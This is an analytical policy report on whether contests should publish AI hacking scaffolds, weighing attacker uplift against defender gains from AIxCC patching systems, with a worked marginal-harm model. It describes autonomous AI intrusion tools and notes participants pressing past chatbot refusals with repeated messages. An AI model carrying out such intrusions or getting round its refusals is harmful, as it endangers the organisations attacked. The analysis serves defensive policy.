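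Attackers could do more damage by attacking more organisations than by working faster. At a success rate of 4.5%, roughly Vapor Panda's, a group that goes from attacking 20 organisations to attacking 200 will break into nine rather than about one, without any improvement in its success rate.

CISA's finding about techniques means organisations can protect themselves with measures they already know, such as installing security updates, requiring stronger logins and taking unnecessary systems off the internet. But they also have to respond faster. ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, which may set off alarms, but the attack can be over before staff agree on what to do. The FBI now recommends automating the first steps of containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, and having people review them afterwards.

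AI agents may also change which weaknesses are worth an attacker's time. The FBI found that ARTEX is particularly good at exploiting neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and applications built for employees. Italy's cyber response team observed agents combining minor flaws into a complicated attack. A skilled person could do the same, but few would spend days searching an obscure portal for small mistakes that might turn out to be useless. Organisations that were safe mainly because they were too tedious to attack could lose that protection.

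Amazon's report about Cairn fits less well with CISA's conclusion. If the attackers discovered a zero-day with Cairn, the tool helped them find a new vulnerability as well as exploit old ones faster. This is one case, and Amazon's finding is tentative. CISA may be right about most incidents, while a few capable groups use the same tools to look for new vulnerabilities.

### Who directs the attacks

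In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs, according to The Hacker News. The FBI emphasizes automation more, describing ARTEX as needing little human involvement once someone has set the objective. The two accounts are compatible, since a person can choose the victim and leave most of the work to the software.

An attacker who chooses one target can reach many others through it. Storm-0940 went after ConnectWise, and its agents then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts. Probably no one considered each of those customers individually. The need for a human operator limits how many campaigns can start much more than it limits how many organisations each campaign reaches.

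So far, there is much better evidence that published scaffolds help experienced attackers do more than there is that they turn beginners into capable attackers. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations, and the Italian team believes that loosely organised attackers also benefit. However, most of the users investigators have named are established groups, including some of the best-known state hackers. Security companies are more likely to recognise and name groups they already follow, so beginners could be common but missing from the public record.

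Companies that help victims of hacking told Reuters they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, Greig reports. Published scaffolds probably contributed, but these overall figures don't show how much. AI models also improved a great deal over that year, and there is no public figure for how many of the breaches involved any of the five tools.

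## Whether attackers would have had the same tools anyway

Salt Typhoon and the other state groups that used ARTEX were breaking into networks before it existed, and they could have paid programmers to build something similar. A beginner who downloaded ARTEX may have had no other way to attack a company. If so, publishing the code made far more difference to the beginner, even if the state groups did more damage with it.

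### A simple model of added harm

A rough estimate of the harm that publication adds needs only three quantities:

added harm = attackers who adopt the scaffold × gain over their next-best tool × time until an equivalent would have appeared

The number of adopters counts only people who use the published scaffold in real attacks, not researchers, authorised testers or people who download the code and lose interest. The gain is the extra harm each adopter does per month beyond what they would have done with the best alternative, which might be an older scaffold, a general coding agent or working by hand. The time runs from publication until the attacker would have built, bought or downloaded something equally good anyway.

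If the gain is measured in extra break-ins per attacker per month, the result is a number of extra break-ins. Because the model multiplies its three quantities, the result can be small when one of them is tiny, even if the other two are large. For example, a scaffold with 10,000 adopters adds no harm if they all already had an equally good tool.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* divides the problem into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm each success does. Its estimates of how AI changes these factors are based partly on scores from tests such as Cybench. But its baseline is an attacker who uses little or no AI, not one who already has other scaffolds.

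Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this kind of difference marginal risk, meaning the additional risk to society compared with existing technology or some other reference point. They were writing about open-weight models, but the reasoning also applies to the software around a model. They say a full analysis identifies the threat, describes existing risks and defences, gives evidence of what the release adds, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states its assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of AI misuse against this list and found six incomplete.

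They also point out that publication can be compared with a more restricted release. A contest organiser who could share a winning scaffold only with approved testers should compare publication with that option, allowing for the chance that a tester misuses the code or loses control of it.

### A worked example

In the example below, only the rebuilding times are real. Petrov and Volkov report that Imperturbable took 17 hours to develop and CAI about 500, and the two solved the same number of challenges in Palisade's first contest. The other numbers are invented to show how the model works.

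Suppose a contest publishes its winning scaffold, and an equally good free one would have appeared three months later. Without the contest's scaffold, a state team could spend 500 programming hours a month building its own, and a criminal group could spend 50. A novice who cannot program would have to wait three months for the free one.

| | State team | Criminal group | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
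| Number that adopt the scaffold | 5 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Extra break-ins per attacker per month | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Time until an equivalent, if rebuilding takes 17 hours | 1 day | 10 days | 3 months |
| Time until an equivalent, if rebuilding takes 500 hours | 1 month | 3 months | 3 months |
| Added break-ins at 17 hours | fewer than 1 | 34 | 300 |
| Added break-ins at 500 hours | 5 | 300 | 300 |

If a criminal group needs 17 hours to build its own version and works 50 hours a month on it, it finishes in 0.34 months, so publication adds 50 × 2 × 0.34 = 34 break-ins. If it needs 500 hours, building takes ten months, but the free equivalent arrives after three months, so publication adds 50 × 2 × 3 = 300 break-ins.

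The total is about 334 break-ins with the low rebuilding cost and 605 with the high one. The cost goes up almost thirtyfold and the total less than doubles, because novices have to wait three months either way. Other assumptions matter more:

| Change to the example | Total at 17 hours | Total at 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 334 | 605 |
| Free equivalent appears after half a month | 84 | 103 |
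| Free equivalent appears after a year | 1,234 | 2,205 |
| Novices already have an equally good tool | 34 | 305 |
| All attackers already have an equally good tool | 0 | 0 |

The result depends mostly on what people who can't build a scaffold could use instead, and on how soon someone would give them one. But that depends on the number of novices, which is invented. With 100 instead of 1,000, the totals would be 64 and 335, and the rebuilding cost would matter most.

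The example also treats every break-in as equally harmful. Five break-ins by a state team could easily do more damage than 300 by novices if the team's targets included a foreign ministry and a power company.

### Why publication might add little

People can often rebuild AI software quickly once they know it works. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model and published it, partly to show that withholding it was futile (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*). A scaffold is ordinary software that doesn't require training an expensive model, and coding agents can now write much of it.

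But Imperturbable took only 17 hours partly because its developer could adapt tools that others had already published. Without those tools, it would probably have taken much longer.

Attackers also have many other tools, including the five that CISA named. Someone who couldn't get Cairn in May 2026 could have used HexStrike immediately or ARTEX about eleven weeks later. But ARTEX's design may be partly based on Cairn's. If so, ARTEX is poor evidence of what attackers would have had if Cairn had not been published.

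Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to one kind of hacking, the automated search for software flaws, and judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low. Free programs for finding flaws had long been available to attackers, defenders could use the same models to find and fix their own flaws, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models.

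That last reason seems outdated after the attacks of 2026. The analysis also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. It covered only the search for flaws, but the published scaffolds that worry CISA carry out whole intrusions.

### RAND's two studies

The strongest reason to think a published scaffold adds little is that a general coding agent may already do the same job. Two studies from RAND, a research organisation, show how quickly these agents improved.

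The AI Security Institute commissioned a randomised trial of whether AI helps less skilled people hack. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 people, from novices to technical users, and gave half of them access to AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three chains of challenges, each representing a complete attack. The AI group used 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as chatbots.

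Access to AI generally did not raise completion rates for the chains by a statistically significant amount. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences could also be due to chance.

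The chatbots may still have helped. Dividing the trial's 157 people by AI access and then by skill leaves at most a few dozen in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. An 18-point gain would be large if it were real. Moderate improvements are also hard to detect with chains that almost nobody can finish. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the opening questions, perhaps because it taught them some basics and encouraged them to continue.

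The models' safeguards probably reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages.

In the later study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, and the whole set cost under $20. The instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when programs stopped responding. In the earlier trial, people had worked on the challenges for eight hours with a chatbot and mostly failed the harder ones.

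No novices took part in the later study. Sperisen and colleagues infer from the simplicity of the instructions that novices could do the same, which is reasonable, though a beginner would still have to install the agent and pick a target. Comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold, because the later one used newer models, put them in an agent and took the human out of most of the work. Nobody was defending the targets, and one model had an easier run than a fresh attack because it built on progress another had already made on the same system.

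Even so, the two results together suggest that novices' alternatives to a hacking scaffold improved. In 2025, the best alternative was probably a chatbot, which gave little measurable help with a complete attack. By April 2026, it was a coding agent that anyone could install, and its success rate on tasks like RAND's was already too high for a specialised scaffold to improve.

Published hacking tools may make more difference against real targets, since Claude Code refused to attack the university network in the ARTEMIS study. A published hacking scaffold that works with many models doesn't depend on one company's permission, which may matter more to a criminal than any improvement in skill. But general software such as DeepSeek Harness can also provide this independence.

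### What a finished tool adds

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, published research helps an attacker only if the attacker is able to use it and was not about to get the same knowledge some other way. They describe attackers who meet both conditions as being in the "Goldilocks zone". A top state team may fall outside it because the team could have done the research itself, and a complete beginner may fall outside it because the research is too hard to apply.

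Which attackers benefit depends on what an organiser publishes. A general description of a scaffold's design helps people who can program but had not thought of that design. Working code also helps people with much less skill. Shevlane and Dafoe use the example of the "script kiddie", someone who runs other people's attack programs without needing much expertise. They also warn against judging a publication by its effect on the most capable attackers, since most wrongdoers have fewer resources.

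This is a good answer to the argument that attackers would quickly reinvent the methods themselves. Seventeen hours is short for a programmer who knows how language models behave, but a novice could spend that long without getting anything to run. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) likewise concludes that AI penetration-testing frameworks lower the skill that attackers need. RAND's later study weakens this point but doesn't refute it. Sperisen and colleagues note that script kiddies used to depend on skilled programmers for attack code, and that Claude Code can now write it on demand.

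It is unclear whether less skilled people gain the most from agents. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on 1,078 teams in Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest, 120 of which used AI agents. Elite teams with agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as elite teams without them, while less skilled teams got weaker results. But solve rates from the same contest suggest the opposite, so the NeuroGrid results don't show who gains most.

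A quickly rebuilt scaffold may also not match the original. Imperturbable and CAI tied on short puzzles, but an intruder needs software that keeps working for hours and recovers from errors. Palisade's own Claude Code agent also tied with them, then fell far behind CAI in the next contest, largely because it had trouble with external machines. Such problems are easy to describe but can take days of testing to fix. An attacker who wants a dependable tool would therefore probably need well over 17 hours to rebuild one, although coding agents have made such work faster since 2025.

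### Evidence from published exploit code

The best measurements of how publication affects attackers concern exploit code, which demonstrates or carries out an attack on a particular flaw. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) covers almost 60,000 flaws added to the CVE list, the standard public catalogue, from 2017 to 2020. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, investigators had detected attacks on 3.7%, and both were true of 1.3%.

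By those figures, attackers used 20% of the flaws with known exploit code and about 2.6% of the others, a ratio of nearly eight to one. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1*, which used older data, put the ratio at seven to one. But attackers often managed without known exploit code, since about two-thirds of the flaws they used had none.

Published code had a stronger association with how widely an attack spread. Among flaws that attackers used at all, those with exploit code had almost 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations, than those without. For flaws that let an intruder run programs on a remote computer, there was nearly 30 times as much activity when exploit code was available.

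Publication doesn't explain all of this, because researchers tend to write exploit code for serious flaws in popular software, and attackers look for the same kind of flaw. The before-and-after figure in Volume 1 is better evidence, because detected attacks rose fivefold after exploit code was published. But news of a flaw can spread at the same time as the code and attract attackers who write their own exploits.

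Cyentia also compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with those whose patch came first. When the code came first, attacks came 98 days earlier on average. Early code did not appear to help defenders in either of the two ways Cyentia considered. Organisations took 112 days to fix half of the affected systems when the code came first, compared with 97 when the patch did, and the signatures that security products use to detect attacks also arrived later. In a smaller sample of 473 flaws, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) found that attackers had the momentum for about 9 of 15 months overall and 12 of 15 when exploit code preceded the patch.

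The 2021 study concludes that early publication helps attackers more than defenders, and says it ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days. But it doesn't seem to have ruled out reverse causation. Exploit code sometimes becomes public because attackers are already using a flaw and someone has captured their program. Kenna Security, which sells software for managing such flaws, commissioned the study and supplied much of the data.

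These results make it plausible that published attack software increases attacks, but the fifteenfold figure can't be applied directly to scaffolds. Exploit code gives an attacker what they lack to exploit one flaw, whereas a scaffold organises a model's work and the hacking knowledge comes from the model. A scaffold may also stay useful for longer, since no single patch can stop it, though it will lose value as better free tools appear. The data end in 2020, when an attacker without exploit code usually needed a skilled person to write it. Agents can now write it, so publication may matter less even for exploits.

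### Evidence from earlier hacking tools

Public penetration-testing tools such as Metasploit, a free framework for attacking many kinds of system, are closer to scaffolds. Security professionals have argued for years about whether to publish them. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, said there was very little evidence for either side.

Litvak, who worked at the security company Intezer, checked 80 public projects for code that also appeared in thousands of malware samples from known groups, and added 29 script-based tools from existing reports. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) describes users ranging from ransomware gangs to government agencies. The least skilled copied code they barely understood and often forgot to remove text that gave them away. More capable criminals customised the code, and the most skilled groups added public tools to their own collections.

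Research on open source attack tools supports the claim that convenient packaging matters. Litvak found that attackers favoured tools that bundle everything they need for an intrusion, and therefore doubted that releasing such tools does much good. Gridinsoft's *Hackers are increasingly using open source tools for attacks* reports that Intezer also found that criminals rarely use tools that require deep understanding, even when the benefits are obvious. Intezer suggested that developers should make their code more complicated before publishing it. Coding agents can now explain and simplify difficult code, so the added complexity would probably deter fewer people today.

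The study also suggests that attackers who can build their own tools don't always choose to. Criminal groups used public software to save money. Turla, a sophisticated hacking group, had used the public tool Metasploit for two years in the first stage of its attacks, because a failed attempt left only traces that anyone could have left. The worked example assumes that a state team stops benefiting from a published scaffold as soon as it could have built its own, but one it built itself would not provide the same anonymity. Another popular public tool would, so a state team loses little if one scaffold stays private and several others are public.

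Litvak's study measured adoption of the tools. It did not estimate how many attacks would have failed without them, or what the groups would have used instead. The history of tools like Metasploit may also understate what a scaffold can do for a beginner, because Metasploit needs a person to plan the attack, while a scaffold can leave much of the planning to a model.

### What a short delay is worth

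Even if attackers would soon have had equivalent tools, a delay gives defenders time to fix known flaws, though how much they fix in that time varies widely. In Cyentia's data, organisations fixed half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, but took five or six months to fix three-quarters. For Linux and SAP software, fixing half took about 900 days.

A three-month delay would therefore protect many systems that run frequently updated software. It would do little for neglected systems, and the FBI found that ARTEX is especially good at attacking those. In the low-cost version of the example, the criminal group needs ten days, and a delay that short would make little difference to either kind of system unless defenders were making urgent repairs at the time.

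Organisations also discover new flaws all the time, so they will still have some to fix when a delay ends. A delay helps most with work they only have to do once, such as replacing weak logins or setting up automatic containment. The Cyentia figures predate AI tools that write and test patches. If such tools shorten repairs from months to days, a short delay will protect more systems than it would have in 2020.

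### If every developer withheld

A developer who expects someone else to publish an equivalent next month has little reason to withhold their own work. In the model, that expectation reduces the added harm from each release. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should ignore that expectation when deciding whether to publish and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

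In the worked example, if several developers each assume that a rival will publish within three months, each can estimate that its own release would add 334 to 605 break-ins, and all of them release. If they all held back for a year, novices would have no free equivalent during that time, and the developers would prevent 1,234 to 2,205 break-ins. Criminal groups could reduce this benefit by building their own scaffolds and selling or sharing them.

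Which question to ask depends on how much the person deciding can control. The organiser of one small contest can't stop an unrelated developer from releasing the next ARTEX, so the effect of that organiser's choice depends partly on how soon a rival tool is expected. A government that funds many contests, or a company that hosts most of them, can set a rule for all entrants and should judge the rule by its combined effect.

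Wrongly withholding a scaffold is easier to correct than wrongly publishing one. An organiser who withholds a scaffold can publish it later, although defenders would miss any benefit from it in the meantime. Publication is permanent, as Kapoor and colleagues note of open-weight models. In *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) found several people still distributing ARTEX after its developer had withdrawn it.

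## What defenders gain from open release

The best evidence that publishing contest entries helps defenders comes from the seven cyber reasoning systems that teams released after DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. These systems work on source code, whereas a scaffold like Cairn breaks into running computers. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final using all seven teams' code, the organisers' database and the teams' own accounts.

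### How the systems found and repaired flaws

All seven teams used fuzzing, which means running a program repeatedly with altered inputs to find ones that make it misbehave. A fuzzer tests many inputs quickly, but it is poor at producing inputs that must follow a complicated format or pass a mathematical check. A language model can read the code, work out what such an input must look like and write a short script that produces it. Five teams had models try to trigger flaws directly, while the other two used them mainly to help the fuzzers.

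To write a patch, the model usually started from the crash report, searched the code for the cause and proposed a change. The system then rebuilt the program and reran it on the input that had caused the crash. Most systems also ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the model got the result and tried again.

The final lasted about 143 hours, and the systems had to run without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs, including Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. Some challenges covered a whole program and others only a recent change to one, such as new code a developer submits for review. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

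| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that fixes it and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's warning is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report linking findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

DARPA (2025) deliberately gave patches three times the weight of discoveries when scoring its competition, whereas a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest awards nothing for repairing the system afterwards. DARPA also gave immediate submissions full points and last-minute ones half.

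Teams also lost points for inaccuracy. A team's score on a challenge fell by 6% if half of its submissions for that challenge were wrong, and by 13% if 60% were wrong. Without these penalties, Theori, a security company, would have finished second and won $1.5 million more in prize money.

### What the final produced

The teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA. Figures of 77% and 61% have also circulated because DARPA originally said there were 70 planted flaws. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA's announcement describes it as a share of the flaws identified. The teams patched 80% of the flaws they found.

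Counts of the real flaws differ too. DARPA reported 18 flaws and 11 patches on the day of the results, while Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws, of which teams patched 12. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers later reproduced 27, but that some were not security problems. For example, the Apache POI project warns users to expect errors of any type when it processes documents, so it does not treat an input that causes an error as an attack.

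The benefit of these systems, like the harm from a published scaffold, depends on what people could have done without them. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, on the same challenges and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Given the inputs that triggered the flaws, a simple patching agent fixed 31 and a 2025 version of Claude Code fixed 33. Six of the contest systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzing had missed. But the researchers concluded that a reliable system using basic techniques could have finished in the top three. Two of the leading systems stalled partway through, probably because one Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space.

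The patches were less dependable than the discoveries. About 16% of the winner's patches and 21% of the runner-up's were wrong. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the simple agent's. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) notes that the contest's organisers also checked patches by hand after the event.

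DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, which is hard to reconcile with what the teams spent. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, the seven teams spent about $355,500 in total, or nearly $1,000 per team for each of the 53 projects in the final. DARPA may have counted smaller units of work as tasks. Team Atlanta, the winner, spent about $3,300 per correct patch and Theori about $1,600, including the cost of finding the flaws. Those prices are low for expert work, but a volunteer could not pay them often.

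### What happened to the released code

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than six months after the contest, the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that built them. The teams had built them for a cloud environment that the organisers shut down after the final. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 cloud machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Without spending limits, such a system could cost more than $1,000 an hour to run. Four of the seven teams later published a local version of their system or a guide to running it locally.

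Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a common platform that runs such systems on one computer. Moving three parts of Atlantis to it took them roughly eight working days. They then ran the ported system on eight open-source projects, with up to 24 hours and $50 of model use for each, and found ten new bugs, three of them severe. Model use cost at most $40 per bug, not counting the computer or anyone's time. The platform's developers came from the same university group as Atlantis, so someone new to the code would probably have needed longer.

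The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, now hosts OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain, the system that finished fourth. It has accepted a third. Woeste reports what the teams found after the contest:

| Team | Flaws found | Progress on repairs |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, 36 patched |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
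| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22, of which 12 in or around the Linux kernel | Not reported |

These results are substantial and include flaws in widely used software such as PHP and OpenLDAP. However, they all came from teams that had competed, which already had their own code and could have searched the same projects even if DARPA had let them keep it private. The results are good evidence that the contest helped defenders, but much weaker evidence that publishing the code did. Figures for maintainers who downloaded and ran a system themselves would be more informative, but none appear to be public.

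### Fixing flaws

Maintainers can use a correct patch, and their users can benefit from it, even if the AI system that wrote it is never released. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an in-house system that had confirmed and written patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Each flaw would have let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 per flaw.

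Someone who runs a system on other people's behalf can also filter its output. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent those privately to six projects.

Relying on an outside team works less well for private software. A bank may not want to send its source code to that team, but it could run a published system itself. DARPA intended the contest designs to work on private code as well as open source. An organiser could instead give copies only to approved companies, but that would leave out anyone who did not hear of the scheme or could not qualify.

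A public release also lets strangers improve the code. Chin and colleagues read all seven teams' code and worked out why the systems were so hard to use, and their platform lets people combine one team's bug finder with another's patcher. They are former competitors, though, so they would probably have qualified for restricted access. An organiser cannot predict every useful contributor, but the most visible improvements came from people it could have expected to contribute.

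Vetted access could have provided most of the measurable benefit so far. That may change if OpenSSF makes the systems cheap and simple enough for ordinary maintainers, but the same improvements would also make the bug-finding parts easier for attackers to use.

### Detecting attacks

Security companies can run a break-in scaffold on a practice network, record what it does, and write rules that recognise the same behaviour on a customer's network. The FBI's published signs for telling ARTEX apart from similar tools show that this kind of recognition is possible.

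Defenders can benefit from a scaffold without its code being public. A few dozen security companies and government agencies could study it under restricted access and write detection rules that protect customers who have never seen it. Early access would be most useful if the scaffold were about to become public, or if an organiser feared it had leaked.

Publishing a scaffold makes attacks that use it easier to detect, but it also creates much of the need for that detection, because attackers can't use a private scaffold unless they obtain it. Attackers can also modify public code, as the ARTEX variants show, so detection rules based on the original may miss some modified versions. No study seems to have measured how many attacks defenders have stopped because they could read a scaffold's code.

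For the AI Cyber Challenge systems, this benefit is close to zero. An attacker would run one on a copy of the target's software, on a computer the victim cannot see, so the victim would notice nothing until the attacker used a flaw the system had found.

### Checking claims about what AI can do

CAI's developers gave transparency as one reason for publishing their scaffold. Transparency also helped explain the results of the AI Cyber Challenge, where Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and Trail of Bits 219.4. After examining the code and records, Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to stability, because Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, kept working throughout the contest while others stalled. The scores alone would have suggested that Team Atlanta had much better technology. Even with all of the code, the researchers could not separate the teams' technical abilities from their breakdowns.

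That check required the organisers' private database as well as public code, and some of the researchers had organised the contest or competed in it. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* scheduled the release of the challenges and data for October 2025, two months after the first code and after maintainers had heard about the flaws. Zhang and colleagues were still waiting for the official release of the competition data when they wrote their 2026 paper. Vetted access was enough for the most thorough check so far, but outsiders have to trust the researchers who had it.

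Others can check a claim about a model if they have the tasks, even without the winning system. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard that scores language models on tasks from the contest. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a set of 54 Java flaws, 20 of them from the contest. The team is preparing controlled access to the set because it worries that models might learn the answers in training, but controlled access could also keep attack methods from criminals.

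If only vetted reviewers can see the winning code, sceptics might suspect that the organisers or their chosen reviewers made a mistake or skewed a result. Publishing the code addresses that suspicion better, because sceptics can test it themselves. This helps most when a claim is surprising and the organiser has a reason to exaggerate, such as selling the winning product.

### Why a patching contest is different from a break-in contest

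A patch to shared software can protect everyone who installs it. When a break-in scaffold finds a reused password in one company's network, changing the password protects only that company. Penetration testers can still do a lot of good with such a tool, but they have to repeat the work for each client, who then has to make the repairs.

Defenders can also look for flaws earlier than attackers can, because a developer can scan new code before releasing it. The contest systems were relatively good at checking new code. Of the 22 planted flaws that they found and ordinary fuzzing missed, 15 were in challenges that covered only a recent change.

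The proof that a patching system produces is also of limited use to an intruder. In the contest, the proof usually only had to make a program crash or behave abnormally. An intruder must also reach the program on a real network and turn the crash into control of the computer. A break-in scaffold carries out those later steps, because a CTF awards points for gaining access.

These advantages depend on people using the whole system as intended. An attacker can take the part that finds flaws and leave the part that repairs them. Chin and colleagues moved three of Atlantis's bug finders to their platform as independent tools, which showed that the separation is practical. Wide use of open-source software also means attackers can read the same code as its maintainers.

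Attackers can also analyse recent changes. A security update changes the faulty code, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions to learn what was wrong, then attack people who have not updated. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, which makes it less useful to keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready.

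Some patching systems now also carry out the later steps of an attack. OpenAI's Linux system, for example, finds flaws, exploits them and patches them. Exploiting a flaw is a good way to prove that it is serious, which helps maintainers decide what to fix first. But if the code for such a system were published, attackers could use it to produce working exploits, which are much more useful to them than crashes.

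Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people could adapt the contest systems to generate attacks, or misuse proofs of real flaws before users have the fixes. They argue that publication favours defence overall because defenders can find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them. This argument is plausible when the maintainer acts quickly and users install the update, but much less so for neglected software.

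### More reports than people can handle

AI can now find flaws much faster than volunteers can deal with them. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once. At the old rate, 200 reports would have taken between 15 months and two years to arrive.

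Many of these reports are wrong or come from people who cannot answer questions about them. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes how the maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports to discourage low-quality AI submissions. Valid reports also take up maintainers' time. According to Chin and colleagues, the maintainers of the video software FFmpeg criticised Google for reporting real bugs without supplying patches.

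The AI Cyber Challenge avoided much of this problem by paying people to do the checking. The security firm Ada Logics reproduced each suspected flaw before telling the maintainers, and sometimes sent them a patch from one of the systems. The checking was so slow that some projects had already fixed their bugs by the time they received a report. Woeste thinks this was probably because teams had given those projects small test programs for their fuzzers, and those fuzzers then found the same flaws. Sharing the test programs was much less risky than sharing a complete attack tool, and it may have helped maintainers sooner.

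A patch saves a maintainer work only if the maintainer can trust it. Diecks reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that a later review of 630 AI-written patches found 20% to 40% were wrong despite passing every automatic check. Combining several systems and selecting the most promising patch reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious, complicated flaws and found that the models seldom produced a complete repair without side effects. Patches for routine flaws are probably better, but someone who knows the project still has to review them.

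Even well-organised efforts have a backlog. Trail of Bits, the contest's runner-up, lists 2,036 potential bugs it reported in an initiative covering 70 codebases. Projects have merged fixes for 466 of them, or 23%, and another 213 fixes are waiting for approval. Some of the remaining reports may need no fix, since the total includes reports that maintainers closed. Users are protected only once they install a merged fix, which can take years, as the Cyentia Institute's figures for Linux and SAP software showed.

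Publishing a bug finder can make maintainers' backlogs worse, because anyone can run it and send them the results. Axios reports that this happened with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people set up to search projects for bugs and submit reports automatically. A contest organiser who gave a tool only to people willing to check their findings and answer questions would lose some potential helpers, but might spare maintainers a good deal of work.

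## How a contest can keep methods private

An organiser who wants to keep winning scaffolds away from attackers can argue from three premises:

1. An evaluator learns what it most needs to know, how well a model hacks with a good scaffold, from the score.
2. Nobody can recall code after other people have copied it.
3. An organiser that keeps a method private can still release it later.

If all three are true, an organiser loses little by waiting and avoids a mistake that it could not undo.

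### Testing the premises

In 2025 Anthropic quietly entered its model Claude in seven hacking competitions. Its report, *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025), gives the results but describes the software around the model only in general terms. Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams in the student contest picoCTF, and solved nothing in PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, which are far harder. Someone deciding how worried to be about the model could learn a lot from those results without seeing any code.

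Other results would have misled readers if Anthropic had published only the ranks. In Palisade's first contest, Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges and came 30th, but a researcher had launched it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd if it had started on time. (Claude was probably the entry called FCT, which Palisade listed as a frontier lab's, because the rank and score match.) In a contest run by Airbnb, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it fourth, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. In picoCTF, a researcher spent part of the contest typing information about the challenges into a chat window, so Claude did not earn its final rank entirely autonomously.

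An evaluator needs to know the score, the model, the budget, the start time and the amount of human help. An organiser can publish all of these and keep the scaffold private. But a score goes out of date when the next model appears, and an evaluator needs the scaffold's code to repeat the test, which is why the AI Security Institute sought scaffolds as well as scores. That need justifies sharing the code with evaluators but not with everyone.

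The premise that nobody can recall published code is the least doubtful of the three. People went on sharing ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI after their owners withdrew them. But a release that nobody can undo may still do little harm, so the argument is strong for a scaffold that clearly beats the free alternatives and weak for one that only matches an off-the-shelf coding agent.

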